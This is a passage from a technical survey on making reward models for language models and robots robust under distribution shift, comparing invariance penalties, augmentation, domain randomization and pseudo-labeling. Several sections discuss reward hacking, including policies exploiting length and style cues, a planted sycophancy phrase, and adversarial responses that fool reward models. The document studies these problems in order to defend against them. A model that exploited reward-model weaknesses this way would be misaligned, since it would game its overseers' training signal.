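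*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes a nonlinear predictor whose penalty is close to zero even though it isn't invariant on inputs far from the training data. It matches the invariant predictor on nearly all training inputs and an ordinarily trained predictor everywhere else. The penalty misses this because it depends only on training inputs. If the target is far enough from the training data, the predictor behaves like the ordinarily trained one on almost every target input.

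In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, acknowledges that the evidence that IRM outperforms ordinary training "was limited", citing studies that include the DomainBed benchmark. Lopez-Paz blames both the difficulty of the optimization and the small amount of information in each label. The lack of information is a particular problem for preference models, since a choice between two responses provides at most one bit.

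### Rewards from several demonstrators

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations of a task. If developers pool demonstrations from several people, the learned reward may favor the habits of whoever contributed most. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) instead treats each demonstrator as a domain and adds the IRM penalty. The method assumes that all the demonstrators pursue the same goal but have different preferences about how to reach it.

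In the simplest version of the method, each demonstrator's penalty is the squared difference between the average features of that person's trajectories and the average the model predicts. The penalty can be zero for everyone only if all demonstrators have the same average features. IRM becomes a form of feature matching here because the demonstrations contain no rejected behavior to compare with.

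For larger problems, Ovinnikov and colleagues apply the penalty to a classifier that distinguishes demonstrations from the policy's own behavior. They tested this on five simulated robots, with ten demonstrations each. The demonstrations came from trained policies, with random noise added to some actions for variety. After learning a reward, they changed the robot's body mass and used the reward to train a new policy from scratch. The table gives the true return, averaged over five seeds, for rewards learned with AIRL, a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. The smoothness penalty is a common regularizer that limits how sharply the reward can change.

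| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Much of the improvement on the walker, hopper and half-cheetah came from having any regularizer. With two other algorithms, the invariance penalty also had the highest average on all five robots, but many results varied widely between runs. Ovinnikov and colleagues chose λ separately for each robot and reported the values that performed best, which a developer who has never seen the target can't do. They call the need for this tuning the method's main limitation.

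### Naming the spurious cue

Many preference datasets don't come with separate domains. If developers already distrust a particular cue, such as length, they can create domains by sorting the responses into length bins. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, do this to pursue counterfactual invariance, which means that a response would get the same reward if it were longer or shorter but otherwise unchanged. Such pairs of responses are hard to obtain, although data augmentation can approximate them. Wang and colleagues therefore require only that rewards have the same distribution in every bin:

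Bradley-Terry loss + λ · (sum over pairs of bins of the distance between their reward distributions)

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which kernel mean matching also minimizes.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. The condition can also penalize a correct reward model if longer responses really are better on average. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested a conditional version, which compares the bins separately among preferred and rejected responses. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), the source of this approach, explains that the right version depends on the causal relation between the cue and the label. The wrong version may fail to produce invariance or may discard useful information.

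In one test, Wang and colleagues trained language models to classify reviews after filtering the data so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table shows the models' accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, averaged over three concepts per dataset.

| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70% | 98% | 99% |
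| IMDB | 74% | 88% | 58% |
| Amazon | 67% | 65% | 82% |

Both versions brought the measured bias closer to zero in all nine cases, including those where accuracy fell. A low bias score alone is weak evidence of a better reward, because a classifier that guesses at random also has no bias.

Wang and colleagues tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, by adding "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected one in the rest. They then drew 50 responses to each test prompt and measured the share of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. This share was 92.67% with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. Requiring all 50 responses to contain the phrase makes small changes look large. If every prompt had the same rate, 19.78% would mean that the phrase still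 appeared in about 97% of responses, compared with 99.8% for the ordinary reward model. The user's suggested answer was always correct in this dataset, so the test measures use of the phrase, not agreement with false claims.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests invariance by plotting the average reward of preferred math responses against their length. Its reward model gave nearly the same average in every length bin, with a standard deviation of 0.03, whereas ordinary reward models scored longer responses much lower. However, a model that gave every response the same score would also pass this test.

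### Disturbing pretrained features as little as possible

A different approach relies on what the language model learned before it saw any preference labels. Reward training usually replaces the model's output layer with a randomly initialized one, and early updates to fit this layer can distort useful features throughout the network. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that keeps its original output layer alongside the new one. Part of the loss trains the original layer to generate the preferred responses. Both layers use the same hidden states, the vectors the network computes for each token, so these must remain useful for generating text as well as scoring it.

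Yang and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on up to 400,000 comparisons. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source and on two other preference datasets.

| Method | Comparisons | Source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 400,000 | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary training | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| With text-generation loss | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
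| Ordinary training | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| With text-generation loss | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

On both outside datasets, the regularized model trained on 40,000 comparisons did better than the ordinary model trained on ten times as many. Freezing the pretrained features completely gave the worst results, so they need some adaptation.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, constrain the hidden states directly. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model during training and adds a penalty to the preference loss:

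λ · (average squared difference between the two models' hidden states on the response tokens)

The penalty usually applies only to the last layer. It raised training time by about 14% in one typical run, and the finished reward model doesn't need the frozen copy.

Le and colleagues tested ANCHOR in weak-to-strong training, which imitates people supervising a model more capable than they are. A small teacher learns from a dataset's own labels, then labels further pairs for a larger student. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested each student on its source and on the two other datasets in the same category. They report three measures:

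- Raw gain is the student's accuracy on the source minus the teacher's.
- Out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on another dataset.
- Net transfer is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy the student lost on the source relative to the teacher.

ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. The 60 results are not independent, because net transfer equals the out-of-distribution gain whenever the student does at least as well as its teacher on the source, and ANCHOR's students always did.

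The transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful gave ANCHOR its second-largest out-of-distribution gain, with Llama, and its only loss, with Qwen:

| Model tested on Anthropic Helpful | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 53.0% | 59.4% |
| Student with ordinary training | 54.4% | 59.4% |
| Student with ANCHOR | 61.2% | 56.8% |
| Large model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels | 61.0% | 58.4% |

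The Qwen student's net transfer was −2.61 points, the best of the four methods because the others lost accuracy on the source. Changing the penalty's strength or layer did not make the net transfer positive. Even with the dataset's own labels, the large Qwen model did worse than the small teacher, so weak labels can't be the only cause.

Averaged over all transfers, ANCHOR's students were 5.45 points less accurate than large models trained on the target's own labels, compared with 6.37 points for ordinary students. Large models trained on the source's own labels were 5.22 points less accurate. ANCHOR therefore removed most of the extra accuracy loss caused by weak labels, but its students still trailed the target-trained models by about as much as the large source-trained models did.

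Le and colleagues also tried simpler ways of limiting change, using Llama and HelpSteer3. Penalizing changes to the parameters instead of the hidden states gave a larger gain on UltraFeedback (9.03 points against 7.93) but a smaller one on Anthropic Helpful (4.16 against 8.19). The weakest of the three anchoring strengths they tested worked best, so an even weaker one might work better. In a small test, a reward model trained with ANCHOR picked the best of four responses 2.2 points more often than one trained the ordinary way. Le and colleagues did not train a policy on the reward.

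### Carrying a reward over through intent

Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, leave the reward unchanged and translate each new scene into terms it already covers. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush into a bag, and the robot later encounters molding clay. GIFT works in three steps:

1. A language model compares the person's demonstrations with other trajectories in the same scenes and writes down the likely intent, such as "pack art supplies".
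2. The language model decides whether each new object is relevant to that intent. If so, GIFT replaces it with the matching training object, here the paintbrush. Otherwise, it marks the object as a distractor.
3. The original reward scores the translated trajectory, with the robot's actual positions and movements unchanged.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, measuring how often the reward picked the preferred trajectory from a pair. GIFT improved this win rate by 20% over the next-best method when packing a backpack or filling a drawer, and by 7% when placing a mug or sweeping up a spill. Matching objects by visual similarity tended to confuse a paintbrush with a broomstick, and matching by word similarity confused it with a toothbrush. Without the inferred intent, the same language model missed many relevant objects. On a physical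 Franka arm, GIFT favored trajectories that packed the clay or stored an iPhone, but this test only ranked a few candidate movements and did not train a policy.

GIFT received the names of the objects, which a robot would normally have to recognize from images. It also treats every relevant object as equivalent to a training object, so it can't represent a preference for clay over a sketchbook. If the demonstrations involve only a paintbrush, they fit both "pack painting supplies" and "pack art supplies", but only the second intent includes the clay. GIFT can't express this uncertainty or ask which intent is correct.

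### Where each approach looks for the preference

Response length in Le and colleagues' datasets shows how differently these approaches determine which features matter. The preferred response is the longer one in 59%, 56% and 56% of pairs in the three helpfulness datasets, but in 43%, 38% and 34% of pairs in the harmlessness datasets.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) assumes that the right features predict the label equally well in every domain. Length nearly does so across the helpfulness datasets alone, so IRM's penalty would do little to remove it. Adding a harmlessness dataset would show that length is not a stable predictor, but it could also cause the penalty to discourage useful features, because annotators judging harmlessness may prefer a refusal that annotators judging helpfulness would reject.

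Counterfactual penalties require developers to name the irrelevant feature. They would penalize reliance on length whether or not its effect varied between datasets, but they would miss any spurious cue that nobody had thought of. They could also remove a legitimate preference for detail.

ANCHOR and the text-generation loss assume that pretraining already produced the right features and that the main danger is losing them. But a pretrained model also represents response length, and neither method prevents the reward layer from giving it a large weight. The methods may therefore help more when a small or noisy dataset would damage good features than when all the labels share the same bias.

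GIFT assumes that the preference follows from a purpose that a language model can infer and state. Using this purpose could exclude a cue such as length even if length predicted every training label, which comparing those labels could not do. But a mistake about the purpose would affect the reward for every new object.

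## Data augmentation and domain randomization

Data augmentation creates new training examples by editing existing ones. Developers must know in advance whether and how each edit changes the correct label. For example, if annotators preferred one English answer to another, that preference should still hold after a good translator translates both into Tamil, so nobody has to label the new pair. Augmentation can make the source data cover more of the target domain. It can also break the correlation between the label and a cue such as length, which the penalties in the previous section do through the loss.

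### Does the edit keep the label?

The answer depends on the prompt or task as well as on the edit:

| Edit | The label survives if | The label changes if |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | the new wording keeps every condition | it loses a word such as "slowly" |
| Added length | both responses get the same filler | only one does, and the user wanted a short answer |
| Formatting | layout makes no difference to the user | the user asked for a table |
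| Translation | both responses come out equally well | the translator garbles the better one |
| Cropped image or clip | the decisive part stays in view | the crop removes the latch or the moment of the grasp |
| Reversed video | each frame has its own label | one "success" label covers the whole clip |

Developers can check edits before training on them. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, generated paraphrases of robot instructions and had annotators check 210 of them, who found that 25 had changed the meaning. A filter made of three language models, any of which could reject a paraphrase, caught 24 of the 25 but also rejected 17 sound ones. It reduced the share of bad paraphrases from 12% to under 1%. For formatting, *SteerRM* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. A language model writes a response in Markdown and then removes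 only the markup, and a program searches the plain version for leftover symbols. An audit of 50 random pairs found no change in content, although a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 6%.

Comparing text embeddings is a weaker check. One test edit in *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) deletes a random word from each response, and the result is accepted if its embedding has a similarity of at least 0.7 to that of the original. Suppose annotators preferred "Do not mix bleach with ammonia" to "Mix bleach with ammonia only outdoors". If the edit deletes "not", the first response becomes the more dangerous one, but the label still marks it as preferred. The edited sentence would probably pass the check because it is fluent and shares nearly all its words with the original.

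Cropping video in time can fail in the same way. *SURF* (2022), a method for learning rewards from comparisons of robot clips, shortens each clip and keeps the original label, on the assumption that a slight shift in time should not change a person's preference. This is reasonable if one robot moves better throughout, but wrong if the person preferred it for a grasp in the last second and the crop removes that grasp.

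### What randomizing a feature does to its weight

In the previous section's example, the response with fewer errors wins in 75% of training pairs and the longer one in 85%, so length gets the larger weight (1.73 against 1.10) and decides every conflict between the two cues. Now suppose a language model makes k copies of each pair, in which a coin toss decides which response is longer. The errors and the label stay as they were. In the combined data,

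share of pairs won by the longer response = (0.85 + 0.5k) / (1 + k)

and the length weight is the logarithm of the corresponding odds. The last two columns give accuracy on two possible targets, one where the longer response wins in only 10% of pairs and one where it wins in 85%, as in the source.

| Copies per pair | Longer response wins | Length weight | Target where length misleads | Target where length matters |
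|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 1.73 | 10% | 85% |
| 1 | 67.5% | 0.73 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 57% | 0.28 | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 53.5% | 0.14 | 75% | 75% |

The weight approaches zero, but a single copy is enough for errors to determine the outcome of every conflict. Accuracy rises by 65 points if length was incidental in the source, but falls by 10 if people wanted the detail, because the copies kept their labels after losing what had made the response better. The training data are identical in both cases, so developers have to know why the annotators chose as they did.

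The *RMGAP* (2026) benchmark contains prompts for which the right answer depends partly on style. Each prompt describes a situation that makes one response the most suitable, but doesn't name that response's style. A reward model trained with augmentation to ignore style would do badly on these prompts.

Some features should affect the reward for some prompts but not for others. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a current reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, on identical responses to prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. The model gave systematically higher scores when the attribute was white or male. That is an error if the question is about code, but the right answer to a medical question may depend on the patient's sex. Swapping the attribute in every prompt as augmentation would correct the error on coding questions but introduce one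 on medical questions where sex matters.

### Borrowed responses

Developers can randomize length because they know to distrust it. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, tried to remove every cue that has nothing to do with the prompt, without listing any. They took each labeled pair, borrowed the responses from two other random pairs, and applied two rules:

- A response written for the prompt beats a borrowed one.
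- Two borrowed responses tie.

Each labeled pair yields eight new comparisons under the first rule and six ties under the second. A borrowed response loses even if it is longer or has more bullet points, so these features stop predicting the winner. In the original data, the longer response won about 60% of the time.

Most of the new comparisons are too easy to teach a reward model anything, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. This expanded the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. They trained the robust model (RRM) and the ordinary one from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. RewardBench is a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, and Chat Hard is its set of subtle conversations. The last three rows are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

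| | Ordinary | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench average | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Best-of-64, corrected for length | 40.5% | 62.8% |
| DPO policy, corrected for length | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| DPO policy, uncorrected | 41.1% | 43.3% |

Each reward model also labeled the responses for a DPO policy, so the experiment covers both selection and training. Most of the policy's gain seems to come from length. ODIN, an earlier method that separates out only length, reached a corrected win rate of 48.3%, and the RRM policy's answers were 29% shorter than those of the ordinary policy. The ties added less than a point.

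The first rule assumes that even the rejected response is an acceptable answer to its own prompt. This can fail for safety data. If the rejected response explains how to build a weapon and the borrowed one is a polite refusal from another conversation, the rule labels the weapon instructions as better. RRM's accuracy on safety still rose by 5 points, so such cases can't have dominated. The second rule treats every quality that doesn't depend on the prompt, including clear writing, as irrelevant.

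### Training on paraphrases

*reWordBench* applies 28 edits to the pairs in RewardBench, including typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and renamed code variables. An edit usually changes both responses, because changing only one could make it worse and justify a lower score. All ten leading reward models that Wu and colleagues tested lost accuracy. In RewardBench's math problems, correct solutions always put the final answer in a LaTeX box, and wrong ones put it under a Markdown heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

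As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on human scores s together with a machine-written paraphrase y′ of each response y, minimizing

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

with α = 10. The second term penalizes any difference between the scores of the response and its paraphrase.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary, original pairs | Ordinary, edited pairs | Penalty, original pairs | Penalty, edited pairs |
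|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues emphasize that the penalty cut the accuracy drop on Chat Hard from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but more than half of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original pairs. Accuracy on the edited pairs rose by 3 to 4 points in three categories and fell in Safety. Adding the paraphrases as extra examples with the same scores gave smaller gains in those three categories.

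Oddly, the penalty barely reduced the drop caused by paraphrasing on Chat Hard, from 6.6 to 6.4 points. It helped there on edits that the model had never seen in training. The penalty may therefore work mainly by making the score less sensitive to all small changes in the text. That would also explain the loss on the original pairs, where small differences sometimes decide which response is better.

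The penalty did help with choosing responses. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and in a second experiment fine-tuned a policy on the selected responses. The penalized model's outputs won up to 59% of comparisons with the ordinary model's. The judge was Llama 3 70B, which had also written the paraphrases, so it may favor a reward model trained on them.

### Edits that change the label on purpose

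*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that uses edits with a known effect on quality. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model is then trained to prefer the original to a degraded version and an improved version to the original.

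An improved answer is often longer too, so these pairs alone could teach the model to reward length. Crome therefore attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. The loss on a tie is

−½ · [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest at d = 0. Srivastava and colleagues also tried paraphrases as ties, but they warn that a paraphrase can change the content by accident. Unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench.

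With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, accuracy on RewardBench was 81.2% for an ordinary reward model, 82.5% for RRM and 87.8% for Crome. Nearly all of Crome's lead over RRM came from the safety and reasoning categories. The lead shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points when a weaker language model wrote the edits, so some of the benefit depends on how well the editing model identifies what makes an answer good.

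Srivastava and colleagues did not train a policy. They used the reward models for best-of-n selection, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Responses per prompt | Crome's pick wins | Ordinary model's pick wins | Tie | Crome's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

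Crome was clearly better, but its advantage in comparisons that weren't ties did not grow with n. The gap in win rates widened because ties became rarer. Under overoptimization, an ordinary reward model should fall further behind as selection gets stronger, but selection from 32 responses, about 2.5 nats of KL divergence, may be too mild to show this.

Crome works without a list of misleading cues, but it relies on a language model to list the qualities that matter. If the language model omits a quality, none of the edited pairs will train the reward model to recognize it.

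Work from 2026 uses edited responses in other ways. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, never train on them as labeled examples. Simple rules remove formatting, filler and stock phrases from the preferred response, and the current reward model scores the result. The original pair then gets the weight

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

where s is the average change in the preferred response's lead, plus a penalty if the edit reverses the ranking. This resembles importance weighting, but the weight measures reliance on surface features, not the frequency of an example in the target. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more attractive style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. On RewardBench 2 the larger model gained only 0.1 points. Weights computed once before training did worse than no weights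 at all, because the untrained model had not yet learned any shortcuts. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained no policy.

*HARVE* (2026) edits a reward model without retraining it. It finds the directions in the model's internal features that are associated with exploitation, using a small number of pairs that each contain a good response and one that exploits a known weakness. It then removes those directions from the reward layer. This made eight reward models harder to exploit than fine-tuning did.

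### Domain randomization

In robotics, domain randomization varies a simulator's textures, lighting, camera positions and physics from one episode to the next, in the hope that the real scene falls within the range of the simulated ones. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to Jakobi's 1997 proposal to completely randomize the aspects of a simulation that have no basis in reality and slightly randomize those that do. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on randomized simulations, and it located real objects accurately enough for a robot to grasp them in clutter.

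The simulator can also label every new scene correctly, because its state records whether the peg is in the hole. But if the random camera position ends up behind the robot's arm, the label is still correct but can't be inferred from the image, so the reward model learns only to guess. Randomizing physical properties such as friction matters less for a detector that judges single images, because friction doesn't affect whether a given image shows the peg in the hole. It matters more for a model that judges progress from motion.

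The clearest evidence that randomization works comes from policies. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) tested door-opening policies in unfamiliar scenes. Policies trained with plain gray objects succeeded 5% to 20% of the time, while those trained with varied materials and lighting succeeded 81% to 86% of the time. Using only a tenth of the materials lowered success by 4 to 8 percentage points, while keeping the lighting fixed lowered it by 15 to 30. Covering more kinds of variation therefore helped more than covering one kind densely.

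### Reward models trained on varied scenes

Few studies have trained the reward model itself on augmented or randomized data. Krack and colleagues varied the position of the gripper camera, chose the second camera at random and drew each instruction from a set of wordings. New wordings then lowered the share of correctly ranked pairs by only 0.2 points. They also applied a model trained on simulated cube-picking to videos of a real robot. The predicted reward looked sensible, but they had no true rewards to compare it with. In *PRISM* (2025), a reward model that takes several camera views as input provides the reward for a policy in simulation, where the positions of the objects vary by up to 10 centimeters. This setup tests whether a policy can learn from the reward, but it varies the layout more than the appearance.

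*AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results for cameras. It fine-tunes Robometer on simulated tasks filmed from a wide range of angles, then tests it on cameras up to 61 degrees outside that range. The table gives the average error in predicted progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, for ordinary fine-tuning with one camera.

| Task | Original Robometer, familiar angles | Fine-tuned, familiar angles | Fine-tuned, far outside the range |
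|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.202 | 0.107 | 0.099 |
| Stack cubes | 0.284 | 0.140 | 0.135 |
| Push a cube | 0.242 | 0.074 | 0.163 |
| Insert a peg | 0.161 | 0.059 | 0.112 |

The benefit extended well beyond the training range on two tasks, but the error roughly doubled on the other two. Giving the model the camera's geometry and a second, fixed view reduced the error on distant cameras to between 0.03 and 0.05 on all four tasks. A second camera can show a peg that the arm hides from the first, which varying a single camera cannot do. Each result comes from one training run, and no run used a single fixed angle for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from varying the cameras.

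Tu and colleagues also used edits that change the label in a known way. Their real videos showed only successful attempts, with progress labels that rose steadily over time, so a model could predict progress by counting frames. To prevent this, they played half of the training clips backward, froze some partway and made others step back and resume, while each frame kept its original label. On reversed test clips, the rank correlation between predicted and true progress was between 0.32 and 0.53 for the original Robometer and between 0.85 and 0.89 after ordinary fine-tuning on the training clips. The edits supply examples of lost progress, but a reversed clip of a cup being stacked looks different from a cup falling. Tu and colleagues did not train a policy.

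Generated images are another source of variation. *Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience* (2023) describes a system that paints new objects and backgrounds into real robot videos. When it replaces a bag of chips with a cloth, it also changes the instruction from picking up the bag to picking up the cloth, so the label stays correct. A policy trained on videos with a painted-in sink placed cans in a real sink in 60% of attempts, compared with none before. The system also improved success detection.

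Jeung and colleagues varied the instruction instead of the image. They gave vision-language models 2,390 robot videos, each with several wordings of the same goal, and asked for a progress score from 1 to 5. They counted how often a model gave the same video a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. When the wordings switched between describing the action and describing the result, this happened for 61% of videos with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 30% with GPT-5.1. Models that contradicted themselves more often also chose worse attempts when selecting from 20.

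Training with a penalty on the variance between wordings reduced the rate for a 4-billion-parameter model from 20% to 5.7%. But the starting model's error of about one point is typical of models with no reward training, so the drop reflects both the penalty and the progress labels. A reward model of the same size trained on robot videos without the penalty had a rate of 8.6%, a much smaller difference. For simple changes of vocabulary, the model trained with the penalty did slightly worse than that reward model (4.2% against 3.4%). Jeung and colleagues used the scores only to select and rank recorded attempts.

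### The price of variety

A model can also become consistent by ignoring its input. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), rewording the instruction cut a robot policy's success rate by 38 points, and training on paraphrases eliminated the drop. Adding a penalty for inconsistent outputs brought no further gain, unlike in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The paper raises the possibility that a policy may stop reacting to new wordings because it ignores instructions altogether. A reward model that ignored the instruction would pass any paraphrase test, but it would also give a robot's behavior the same score whether the instruction was "open the drawer" or "close the drawer". Developers should therefore test edits that should change the score as well as edits that shouldn't.

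Many augmented inputs are also unlike anything in the target. A trained policy rarely answers a question about cooking with a response about tax law, yet RRM's comparisons consist largely of such mismatches. *RoboRender* (2026) similarly criticizes randomized textures for producing incoherent images that still don't match real materials and lighting. It instead generates realistic video from the simulation.

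Fitting unrealistic inputs leaves a model less capacity for realistic ones. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) describes this trade-off for policies, where the range must be wide enough to include the target but narrow enough for a model of limited size to learn. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that randomization is inefficient and can leave performance uneven across scenes. The reward models show signs of the same problem, such as RRM's 4-point loss in reasoning.

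Augmentation protects a reward model only against the variations its designers chose, and a policy trained against that model can produce others. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) therefore searches for responses that fool the current reward model and adds them to its training data. The resulting reward models were harder to exploit and led to better policies when used for RLHF.

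## Learning from unlabeled target data without aligning it

Unlabeled target data reflect the changes that actually occurred, including any that an augmentation's designers missed. Developers can train on these data without weighting the labeled examples or matching feature distributions. Most of the methods below assign artificial labels to target responses. Others use the responses to teach the model something other than preferences, such as what typical answers look like.

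### Training on the model's own labels

Pseudo-labeling is a loop:

1. Train a reward model on the labeled source pairs.
2. Score the unlabeled target pairs and mark the higher-scoring response in each as preferred.
3. Keep only the confident choices, for instance those with a probability of at least 0.8.
4. Retrain on the labeled and pseudo-labeled pairs together, then return to step 2.

Suppose the target contains 900 pairs of answers about cooking and 100 about medicine. The reward model assigns 85% probability to each of its choices, so the threshold keeps them all. On cooking, it picks the better answer in 85% of pairs, and its mistakes are random. On medicine, it always picks the longer answer, because the longer one won in 17 of the 20 medical pairs in the source. In the target, the longer answer is better in only 20% of medical pairs. The model is therefore right in 765 + 20 = 785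 of the 1,000 pairs.

Now suppose that one simple rule is right for all the cooking pairs, and that the retrained model can learn only simple rules. It can't reproduce the scattered mistakes in the cooking pseudo-labels, so it learns the rule that most of them follow and gets all 900 cooking pairs right. The medical mistakes are systematic, so retraining doesn't correct them. The labels now favor the longer answer in 117 of 120 medical training pairs, which raises the model's confidence in that answer from 85% to 97.5% while accuracy stays at 20%. Overall accuracy rises from 78.5% to 92%, but a higher confidence threshold in the next round would not remove the medical errors.

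*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ran three rounds of this loop with a threshold of 0.8. Gemma 2B started with labels for a quarter of the data and Llama 3 8B with labels for a sixteenth. PairRM, a small existing reward model, received no new human labels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and on its Chat Hard category.

| Model | Average before | Average after | Average with all labels | Chat Hard before | Chat Hard after | Chat Hard with all labels |
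|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% | 36.0% | 35.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% | 40.8% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| PairRM | 58.0% | 70.1% | not tested | 53.3% | 43.0% | not tested |

The averages come close to those of models trained on all the human labels. On Chat Hard, Gemma did worse than guessing throughout. He et al. attribute this to conflicting length preferences, since Chat favors longer responses and Chat Hard favors shorter ones. More human labels did not help Gemma either, so the pseudo-labels preserved this error but did not cause it. PairRM's 10-point drop is clearer evidence of harm, because pseudo-labels were its only new training signal. Llama recovered from a similar starting point, so a larger model can sometimes overcome such an error. For Gemma and Llama, the labeled and unlabeled pairs came from the same collection of datasets.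 Their results therefore show that pseudo-labels can replace many human labels, but provide less evidence about how well pseudo-labels work on a shifted target.

### Single responses

Deployed systems often store one response per prompt, so there is no second response to compare it with. A high score from a Bradley-Terry model doesn't by itself show that a response is good, because adding the same constant to both scores for a prompt doesn't change the model's loss. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the preferred and rejected responses score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. Both rankings are right, but any single threshold for good responses would misclassify at least one of the four.

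PerSPL adds a penalty on the squared average of the two scores in each labeled pair, which pulls both pairs in the example toward 0.5 and −0.5. It then fits a curve for each user that converts a response's score into the probability that the user would prefer it, and pseudo-labels only responses with a high or low probability. The drawback of this centering is that the penalty pushes the losing answer below zero even when both answers to a prompt are excellent.

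On four benchmarks with five random seeds, PerSPL's average accuracy was 0.3 to 2.6 points higher than the best baseline's. The gain was largest for new users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with only 12 labeled pairs per user. The gains are modest, as one would expect when the labels come from the model's own scores.

### The most common answer as the preferred one

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) based pseudo-labels partly on agreement among the policy's answers. Their method, RLP, first trains a reward model and a policy in the usual way. It then samples ten answers to each instruction from the policy and groups those with the same meaning, using a language model to check whether two answers imply each other. If the largest group contains at least half of the answers, RLP takes that group's highest-scoring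 answer as preferred and a random answer from the other groups as rejected. It then retrains the reward model on the human and synthetic pairs and trains a new policy from the original starting point.

Agreement is reasonable evidence when a question has one right answer. But good answers to an open-ended request differ in meaning, so the threshold mostly excludes them. For example, answers about which fruit to add to a fruit salad had an agreement of only 0.2. The synthetic pairs therefore leave out much of what a chatbot does.

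The labels were also poor, matching a simulated annotator's choice in 59% of pairs, compared with 56% when the reward model ranked two answers. If the errors are random, about 30 such labels measure a weak preference as precisely as one correct label. But the errors may not be random, since the preferred answers averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449.

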